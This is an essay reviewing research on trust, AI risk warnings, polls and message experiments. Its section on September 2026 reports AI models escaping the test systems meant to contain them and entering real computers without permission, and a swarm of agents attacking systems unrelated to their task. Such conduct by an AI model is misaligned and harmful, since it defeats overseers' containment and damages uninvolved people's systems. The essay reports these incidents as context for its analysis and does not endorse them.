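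They also distinguished single events, such as an accident, from policies, such as careful selection and training of staff. People can learn about conduct on many occasions from a policy. The table gives the average size of the change in trust in nuclear managers, first in Slovic's original data and then in the new study, which used a shorter scale.

| | Slovic's items, good news (maximum 7) | Slovic's items, bad news (maximum 7) | New items, good news (maximum 3) | New items, bad news (maximum 3) |
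|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single event | 2.50 | 5.10 | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| Standing policy | 3.64 | 4.35 | 1.69 | 1.68 |

In Slovic's data, a bad event affected trust twice as much as a good one, but the gap between bad and good policies was much smaller. In the new study, the gap for policies disappeared. The nuclear part of that study had only about 36 participants, but the reanalysis of Slovic's larger sample shows a similar pattern. Eiser and White conclude that managers who want trust should tell people about policies that constrain managers' behaviour over time and spend less effort publicising single good deeds.

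Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, object that policies and events differ in more than breadth, because a policy describes intentions and procedures while an event is an outcome. They tested a different distinction, between what people experience and what they only hear described. In a computer game, Chinese students could take a guaranteed ¥10 or leave the decision to a partner. The partner, who was in fact the computer, could split the money evenly, ¥15 each, or take ¥22 and leave the student ¥8.

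On a nine-point scale, students who found that the partner had been fair became 0.40 points more willing to take the chance again, while those whom the partner had short-changed became 1.32 points less willing. In a second experiment, other students instead received a statistic saying that the partner had either an 80% or a 20% chance of being fair. The encouraging and discouraging figures had roughly equal effects on their willingness.

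The first difference was only just statistically significant. Personal experience also can't be necessary for the asymmetry, since Slovic's students only read about the plant. But the experiments give some reason to expect that people whom a chatbot has misled will lose trust more sharply than people who read about its error rate.

### Does lost trust return?

Slovic's hypothesis is about how quickly and easily trust is lost and gained, so evidence of recovery matters as much as evidence of decline. Eiser and White point out that if people permanently withdrew trust after every mishap, none would be left by now. Trust in public institutions fell steeply between the 1950s and the 1970s, then roughly levelled out, and in some institutions it rose.

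Eiser and two colleagues happened to send out a survey on nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl disaster, and they questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown, both to a plant about 16 kilometres away and to building new plants. But the change was modest, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones very well. The survey measured opinions of nuclear power, so it's only indirect evidence about trust in those who run the plants.

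*Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* measured trust itself, using Eurobarometer polls carried out for the European Union. After a series of bad news stories, British trust in the people and organizations managing the risks of biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999. By 2002 it had risen sharply, although the hypothesis predicts a slow recovery. It rose despite more bad publicity in May 2000, when the British press heavily covered the discovery that farmers had unknowingly planted unapproved genetically modified canola. Polls alone cannot explain why trust recovered, but they show that it can return within a few years.

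Research on individual relationships is less clear. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* cites extensive evidence that people lower a good opinion of someone more readily than they raise a bad one. By contrast, *Motivated Cognition in Cooperation*, another review, reports that beliefs about bad people are easier to revise than beliefs about good people, and suggests that this flexibility leaves room for later cooperation. Neither review establishes how the public comes to forgive a company.

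### A failed replication of a different finding

Changes in trust would matter more for AI if people relied on trust to judge how dangerous it is. In a study published in 2000, Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked 90 students about 25 hazards. Students with more confidence in the authorities regulating a hazard thought it less risky, but only if they felt they knew little about it. This seemed to show that people rely on trust when they think they lack knowledge. Most people know little about how AI works, so one could infer that their opinion of its risks depends heavily on whom they trust.

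Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 risks, and preregistered it by recording their plan before analysing the results. The participants were American online workers and students at universities in Germany and the Netherlands. People who trusted the authorities more again saw less risk, whether or not they felt knowledgeable. The link was slightly stronger among people who felt they knew more, with a standardised coefficient of −0.18 compared with −0.15 among those who felt they knew less. This difference is tiny, but it is in the opposite direction to the original result.

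Pauer and colleagues suggest that the first study's result may have been due to chance, given its small sample, or that easy access to information online has changed how people use trust. In an analysis they had not planned in detail, they found that trust was slightly more closely linked to perceived risk among people who felt they lacked personal control over the risk. This finding seems relevant to AI, which most people can do little to control, but it needs a separate test, and AI was not among the 33 risks studied.

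In their replication, Pauer and colleagues tested whether trust matters more to people who feel ignorant, and found that it does not. They gave people no good or bad news and did not measure trust before and after any event, so their results are not evidence for or against trust asymmetry, the idea that trust falls faster than it rises.

### What follows for AI companies and their critics

Some experiments have tested whether people lose trust in machines more easily than they gain it. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people's average trust in a robot was 65.3 after they had read a short document about it. Trust rose 11.2 points to 76.5 when the robot delivered some material successfully, then fell 19.5 points to 57.0 when it failed. But the failure came after the success, so trust may have fallen further because expectations were already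 high. An apology and a sad face brought trust back to 65.6, almost exactly its starting level.

People's stated trust may also recover more slowly than their behavior. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, a 2025 experiment, people worked with an AI system that went through a phase of making errors. Once the errors stopped, their joint performance with the system and their self-reported reliance on it returned to earlier levels, but their stated trust did not.

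One AI system's misconduct can damage the reputation of others. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports an experiment with 720 people in which an immoral act by one chatbot made participants think worse of the morals of chatbots in general. An immoral human assistant initially had the same effect on opinions of human assistants, but in further work the effect persisted only for AI. The experiment measured moral judgement, not trust. Eiser and White describe a similar effect on trust, in which one doctor's failure to recognise a danger lowered trust in doctors as a group.

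None of these experiments measured trust in an AI company, so applying their results to AI companies is an inference. Incidents and broken promises seem likely to reduce trust in the firms that manage AI's risks, and perhaps in their competitors too. If people judge AI companies as Slovic's students judged the power plant, concealing an incident will damage trust more than having one that staff bring under control. Giving an outside body real power to stop a dangerous project should earn more trust than donating to a good cause.

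Public attitudes probably make the companies' position worse. *The guarded engagement loop*, a 2026 article, cites surveys that show the same unease among Americans as the polls Gioino cites. In this respect AI looks more like nuclear power than pharmaceuticals, so bad news about AI companies should carry extra weight because it agrees with what many people already think.

The bad news in Slovic's study was about what the plant's managers had done or failed to do. An independent researcher who warns that people may lose control of AI is not reporting her own misconduct, and nothing in Slovic's results implies that listeners will trust her less for the warning. The studies of health risks and threatening information suggest that she may have an advantage over someone who says AI is safe. This is also an inference, since those studies did not test messages about AI. A reputation for competence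 does not guarantee a reputation for honesty, and the advantage might not last after repeated false alarms.

Prior attitudes could also help her with part of the audience. People who are already uneasy about AI will probably find a warning more believable than reassurance, while enthusiasts may dismiss the warning. If so, Altman's proposal that companies explain AI's benefits would work least well on the people they most need to persuade.

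An AI company that warns of a risk is in a more awkward position because it also manages that risk. Listeners may take the warning as candour, as an admission that the company's products are unsafe, or as a sales pitch, and we can't tell which from Slovic's study. The company would come closer to Pan Am's mistake if it promised the public that its safeguards worked and they then failed.

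## Do people believe AI companies that warn about their own products?

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly within days of one another that their industry should slow down because AI was becoming too dangerous. Their companies also expected to make fortunes from it. Journalists, campaigners and the American president all had theories about the companies' motives, and a polling firm asked 2,064 Americans whether AI leaders meant what they said.

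### What happened in September 2026

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that some of their models had escaped from the test systems meant to contain them and got into real computers without permission, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The disclosures came within about a week of each other. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at the two companies, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that this was a "marketing stunt". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

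Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September that this estimate was "not unreasonable", as Ball describes in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

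Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, and gave two reasons for changing his mind. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also disturbed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

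Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that none of this meant halting model training.

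Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the Anthropic CEO's call for a slowdown the same day (Murphy, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, 2026). Altman called the plan for outside evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). OpenAI also said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work.

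Donald Trump responded on Monday 14 September in a series of posts on Truth Social. "I am the Hoax Buster," he wrote in one, quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), and he compared the fear of AI taking control to warnings about climate change, which he also rejects. He called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" and said he was a sufficient guardrail himself, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation.

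The companies then took their warnings to the United Nations, where Altman attended a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

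### Three suspicious readings

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not". In a version of the most popular joke about them, he writes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle your work emails. He thinks that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations have to be selling something immensely powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the human race. He points out that Musk and others signed a similar warning in March 2023, before investors put hundreds of billions of dollars more into the industry. He does not accuse anyone of lying, and he thinks the risks can be real.

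Serazio's own research doesn't fit this theory well. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Other commercials he mentions offer help with book clubs and eulogies. If danger sold AI to ordinary customers, more commercials would probably resemble Anthropic's, which shows a burning house and tombstones. The theory is more plausible for investors, who may care less about whether people like a product than about how much of the economy it could take over.

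Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again pushing aside dangers that exist today, such as military AI systems that "are already used to kill people". On this view, companies are more comfortable discussing an unproven future threat than surveillance or the environmental cost of data centres. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, also worries that people who blindly believe the extinction warnings will miss economic and social upheaval. His concern is the effect of the warnings, whatever the companies' motives. Experiments could test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

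Amodei's essay is a poor example of distraction, at least on hacking. The Associated Press listed uncontrolled hacking incidents among the subjects that companies would rather avoid, but Amodei based half of his argument for slowing down on one such incident and said that less severe ones had occurred at Anthropic. He also called economic disruption a serious risk. Shoker's example, the use of AI in war, is harder to answer because neither of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down concerns it.

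Others suspect regulatory capture. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that an industry should not police itself.

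Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators and, as part of Amodei's plan, wants governments to require the same of the other leading companies. This fits the capture theory rather well, because a firm that has already paid for a safeguard loses little when the law imposes it on everyone. But a firm that sincerely thought the safeguard necessary would ask for the same law, so we can't infer Anthropic's motive from the request. Anthropic's spokesperson replied to the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

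### Alexander's reply

Alexander thinks all of these stories are clearly false as accounts of a corporate plot, and he gives three arguments. The first is that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried. He cites Grace and colleagues' survey of mostly academic researchers, both for its extinction estimates and for its finding that 72% of them thought AI safety research deserved higher priority. He adds that two of the three scientists known as the godfathers of AI, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began warning the public in 2023. Hinton put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 50%.

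The survey is strong evidence that company executives did not invent the fear. It is weaker evidence that independent researchers are "just as concerned" as company staff, because Alexander gives no separate figures for the two groups. Hinton is also an imperfect example of independence, because he worked at Google until he resigned to speak out. Alexander concedes that the third godfather, Yann LeCun, is not worried. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, which counts against the idea that people issue warnings because they own AI companies.

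Ball objects to this kind of evidence for a different reason. He complains that journalists assume the people who make AI must know best what it will do, and he quotes the linguist Emily Bender's concern about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". He says Silicon Valley has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and now seems to believe it. Surveying AI researchers cannot resolve his objection, because he doubts that building AI qualifies anyone to forecast the fate of humanity. Even if he is right, the forecasts could still be correct, and people outside the field have no better record of predicting extinction.

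Warnings from former employees are harder to dismiss as attempts to boost a company's share price. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit that works on alignment, and later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. People who leave can still gain attention, or donors for a new organisation.

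Alexander's second argument is that the leaders were worried long before they had companies to promote. A 62-page transcript from October 2013, when Amodei did not yet work in technology, records him debating strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei told a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could learn to cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who outlined to OpenAI's executives how a coalition of laboratories might avert such a race, a proposal that resembles the second step of Amodei's 2026 plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which sets out principles for legislation, Amodei likewise dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, well before Anthropic existed.

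This history makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell shares. But he could have held them for thirteen years and still chosen when to publish for commercial reasons. The Associated Press reported that the companies saw Coxon's resignation as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders at a time when they needed new capital.

Alexander also argues that a plot of this kind would be incredibly dumb. Some of what followed supports him. The president attacked the companies' position, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who agreed with Coxon, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Both developments, which came within a fortnight, would have been unwelcome to a company that wanted only light regulation and a friendly White House. But companies do adopt foolish strategies, and this one would look less foolish if it were aimed at investors.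 Nobody has measured how the warnings affected what investors would pay for a share of Anthropic.

In much of this argument, the two sides are addressing different claims. Alexander is refuting the claim that the warnings are a conspiracy, and he has much better evidence on that point. Serazio, Karpf and Ball can accept nearly everything he says, because someone who sincerely believes a warning may still profit from it, be the wrong person to write the rules, or be mistaken.

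### How listeners judge a motive

Most people who hear a warning on the news haven't read the speaker's past statements, so they have to guess at motives from what they can see, starting with what the speaker stands to gain. In an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, people read arguments about the powers of the courts and prosecutors. A convicted criminal persuaded them poorly when he argued for reducing those powers, which would have benefited him, and much better when he argued for increasing them. Psychologists call an argument that goes against the speaker's own interest a statement against interest.

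Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, distinguished two reasons a listener may distrust a speaker. The speaker may know the truth but be unwilling to report it (reporting bias), or his background may have given him a distorted picture that he reports honestly (knowledge bias). They found that a speaker was more persuasive when he took a position that people had no reason to expect from his background or audience. A listener who thinks an AI company's warning is a marketing stunt suspects reporting bias. The company can answer that suspicion by proving it is sincere, but this would not answer Ball, who suspects knowledge bias.

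When an executive says his product might kill people, he seems to be speaking against his own interest. Listeners might conclude that he is honest, or that he must be getting something out of saying it. Trump was suspicious when he asked why AI bosses would want regulation, which also seems to be against their interest. Listeners are probably more likely to be suspicious if they can think of a hidden benefit, and by late September newspapers had suggested several.

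The speakers also differed in what they gave up. Coxon left his job, while Amodei kept his and proposed a slowdown that would bind his rivals as well. He wrote that coordination would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which may reassure his investors but makes the proposal less of a statement against interest. Admitting outside evaluators is a better test of his motives, because the company gives up some secrecy and the evaluators could publish embarrassing reports. OpenAI made a similar sacrifice when it delayed its share sale, if it did so for safety.

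Shared values also matter, as Twyman and colleagues found in an experiment on advice about risk. A listener who thinks billionaires share none of her values may therefore discount Amodei's warning before considering what he gains from it. Her existing attitude to AI may also affect the motives she attributes to him, as attitudes to genetically modified food affected perceived motives in Frewer and colleagues' study. None of these experiments used warnings about AI.

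### How much should self-interest discount a warning?

Listeners can be more or less suspicious of a warning, and an example with made-up numbers helps show how much their suspicion should matter. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. She can picture 100 possible worlds that look the same to her, 20 of them dangerous and 80 safe. She hears a warning in some of these worlds, and she wants to know what share of the worlds with a warning are dangerous.

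| Who gives the warning | Warnings in the 20 dangerous worlds | Warnings in the 80 safe worlds | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with nothing to gain | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Someone whom the warning also pays | 16 | 48 | 25% |
| Someone who would warn regardless | 20 | 80 | 20% |

In a hypothetical case, a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. A disinterested speaker would warn her 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, so his warning is four times as likely if the danger is real. Given her starting estimate, half of his warnings would be correct, so hearing one should raise her estimate to 50%. A speaker who profits from warning would also warn her 80% of the time if the danger were real, but 60% of the time if it weren't. His warning is only 1.33 times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise her estimate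 only to 25%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 4 gives even odds, or 50%, and multiplying by 1.33 gives odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. The multiplier is called the likelihood ratio.

A company's motive to warn can make its warning uninformative, but it can't by itself make the danger less likely. If a company would warn whether or not the danger was real, a listener who thought the danger was 20% likely before the warning should still think so afterward. The companies' motives therefore don't justify concluding that AI is safe. That conclusion would require companies to be *more* likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is.

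Further warnings should raise a listener's estimate only if they are independent. Suppose the listener at 25% then hears a disinterested researcher who reached his view separately, and whose warning is again four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Her estimate rises to about 57%. If the researcher is only repeating what the company told him, it should stay at 25%. Much of the dispute between Alexander and Ball is about whether the warnings are closer to hundreds of separate judgements, as Alexander thinks, or to one story that an industry has taught everybody to tell, as Ball does.

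The example also makes Amodei's long record seem less helpful to his credibility. If he was already convinced of the danger in 2013, before any of today's systems existed, he might well be warning about AI now even if it were safe. His changes of mind are more informative. He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he says recent events made him reconsider. Listeners can check those events for themselves.

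### Distrusting the speakers but believing in the danger

Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against the use of AI for surveillance and warfare, took this last approach two days after Amodei's essay appeared. Its *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) quotes the group's director, Evan Greer: "We can’t really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say." She still thinks the technology is dangerous, and wants Congress to pass strict rules that hold companies accountable for the harm they have already done and prevent future harm. She also wants lawmakers to take advice from independent researchers, civil society and the communities that AI affects most, and to avoid entrenching the largest companies.

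She calls the companies untrustworthy but asks people to take their claim of danger seriously. This is consistent as long as her belief in the danger rests on something other than their word, such as harm that AI has already done or the judgement of independent experts. Karpf similarly combines distrust with concern when he suggests taking Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop giving him so much power. Both see distrust of the companies as a reason for regulation.

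So people can lose trust in the speaker and still believe in the risk. Trump also distrusts people who warn about AI, but he concludes that the danger is a hoax and that new rules are unnecessary. A poll that measured only trust in AI executives could fail to distinguish him from Greer.

### What Americans told Politico's pollsters

Politico commissioned a poll from the London firm Public First, which questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay appeared. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These groups add up to 63% of respondents, the total given in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious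 But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

About half of those polled said that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity believe what they are saying. Only 26% said the warnings are marketing, meant to make the leaders' products seem more powerful or important.

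| | All adults | Harris voters, 2024 | Trump voters, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| See at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Would pause development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Would continue development | 31% | 28% | 40% |

Three in five Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of something Trump was calling a hoax, although some of them will have answered before his posts of 14 September. The parties disagreed more about what to do than about the risk.

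These answers are evidence against the idea that the public has simply dismissed the warnings as marketing, but the 26% figure doesn't measure everyone who is suspicious. The marketing answer covers the theory that the warnings are advertising, but not the theories that they are a distraction or a bid for regulatory capture. It also contrasts marketing with genuine belief, so people who agree with Serazio that a warning can be both had no obvious answer to choose. And people can believe the leaders are sincere without trusting them to do the job. Karpf, for example, might well have been among the half who think the leaders mean what they say.

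The poll also cannot show that the warnings made people afraid, because nobody asked the same questions before the warnings. The nearest comparison is a poll of 3,008 registered voters, carried out for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June and described by Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In that poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The difference between that 27% and Politico's 63% does not establish a rise over the summer, because "likely" is a much stronger word than "moderate risk" and registered voters are not the same population as all adults. Politico's two highest categories add up to 37%, which is closer to the earlier figure, but even that comparison is rough.

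Jain's poll also gives a reason to doubt Landymore's headline that most Americans are terrified. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of the whole sample thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. Some of these people may doubt that politicians can do anything about the risk. Others may have been expressing a general dislike of AI when they chose the gloomiest answer, which would also help explain why 17% of Politico's sample were "almost certain" about a question on which experts are so divided.

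## What have experiments with AI risk messages found?

Experiments can show whether a warning changes anyone's mind, which Politico's poll could not. Researchers show a message to some people and not to others, or question the same people before and after they see it. The results so far suggest that a single message can change how dangerous people think AI is and slightly increase their support for regulation. Very few researchers asked people what they thought of whoever gave the warning.

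### How far one message moves people

Reading a single sentence about AI's benefits or risks does little to change support for developing it. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment in a national American survey, some people read that AI could make everyone safer and solve many of the world's problems, while others read that it would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second, and 58% among people who read neither sentence. Showing people pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

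In May 2024 another team tested whole articles on about 3,000 Americans. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news story of roughly 400 words about how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and schools, while others read a gloomy one of similar length about the same subjects. On seven-point scales, the gloomy story lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and their support for developing it by 0.67, and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The positive story raised expectations by 0.40 and support for development by 0.24, but had no clear effect on support for regulation.

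Bad news changed opinions of AI two or three times as much as good news did. Slovic's students similarly said that bad news would change their trust in a power plant's managers more than good news would. However, the two AI stories may not have been equally strong, and they dealt mostly with everyday harms and benefits.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes an early test, from 2023, of messages about extinction. The Observatory, which campaigns to make such threats better known, showed news articles or videos to 500 American and Dutch adults. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles. The test had no control group, and people who answer the same question minutes apart, before and after an alarming video, can easily guess which answer the researchers hope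 for.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects opinion. They gave 718 Americans explanatory articles about language models or recommendation systems, with or without phrases such as "how they think". The wording made little or no difference. Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other severe harms. The researchers included this packet to check that reading could change anyone's mind in a single session.

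After reading the Doomsday packet, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing can make AI safe. The evidence for the first change was much stronger. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Oddly, given what people had just read, the evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about humans losing control of AI.

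Safety testing is one of the main protections that people who warn about AI ask for, so the fall in confidence in it matters. A warning could convince people of the danger and also persuade them that the proposed remedy doesn't work. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and they analysed the Doomsday readers on their own, so part of the fall could come from the change in questions. Comparing these readers with the people who read neutral articles, who also answered both sets of questions, would help show whether it does.

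In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin and the campaigner Nate Soares surveyed people who came to hear Soares talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, so he was helping to measure the effect of his own talk. He spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13.

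About 180 people attended, and 89 filled in both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded, choosing from seven bands such as 40–60%. The average estimate, using the middle of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 61% of people chose the same band both times. How much they had already heard about the subject made a large difference.

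| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The people who knew least moved furthest towards the speaker, which seems to support the deficit model. But everyone in the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll. People who find such talk absurd, or who distrust those who engage in it, would mostly not have attended. The drop among experts amounts to two people, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some attendees may have felt pressure to agree. They did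 not ask attendees whether they trusted Soares.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In September 2026, Sarah Shoker complained that talk of existential risk was pushing aside dangers that exist today. The complaint dates back to at least 2023, when a *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Their claim is causal, and it's harder to prove than it looks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, points out that investment in AI and talk of extinction may have grown together because ChatGPT caused both. Even if the talk did attract money to the industry, it would not necessarily have reduced attention to present harms.

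Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether headlines about AI's existential threats distract ordinary readers from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total, most of them American and 1,500 British. People in three groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

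The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines distract people from immediate harms, they should also have lowered people's ratings of those harms. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
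|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would have a serious impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 fits the distraction hypothesis. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would pass by chance even if none were true. After they corrected for this, the −0.42 narrowly missed statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 people. The only change in the table that survived the correction was the +0.18, which is in the opposite direction. In every group, including the control group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. In a University of Zurich statement, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

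This is good evidence that readers who become more worried about extinction don't become less worried about bias or lost jobs. But survey respondents can rate every risk as worrying, while a parliamentary committee has limited time and must choose which risks to discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. Shoker was talking about companies and governments, so Hoes and Gilardi have not refuted her. Testing her claim would require tracking what legislators debate and what funders pay for.

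### Which danger moves people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues from psychology that people recoil from talk of extinction, and it also reports a test of messages. Its authors, who come from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and a campaign agency, want the public to press for rules on AI. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

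The experiment tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly, with existential risk last overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most parts of the population, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

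A method like this ranks messages against one another but does not measure how well any of them works. The ranking would be the same whether all 18 messages led people to sign petitions or none did. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and a single one about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the whole mental health score. In the focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the subject with politics because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

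The paper's suggestion that people respond to dangers they can imagine happening to their own family explains the ranking better than its other suggestion, that people shun existential risk because they avoid reminders of death. If people were avoiding such reminders, they should also have shunned weapons of mass destruction. They should have disliked the theme of children too, since it led focus groups to talk about young people who died by suicide after using chatbots. Competing concerns may also play a part. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that Americans who rejected making AI extinction risk a global priority most often objected that other problems, especially climate change, mattered more.

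The survey did not ask about trust, so it does not show that messages about extinction reduce it. Switching to messages about jobs and children could even make campaigners look calculating, if their audience found out that they were privately very worried about extinction and chose those topics because they tested well. Campaigners could avoid this by saying openly that they worry about all of these.

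### Fear, and something to do about it

Health campaigners have argued for decades over whether it helps to frighten people. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, also American, thinks they don't work. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* outlines a popular theory that a frightened person may try to control either the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated, or the fear, by resisting the message.

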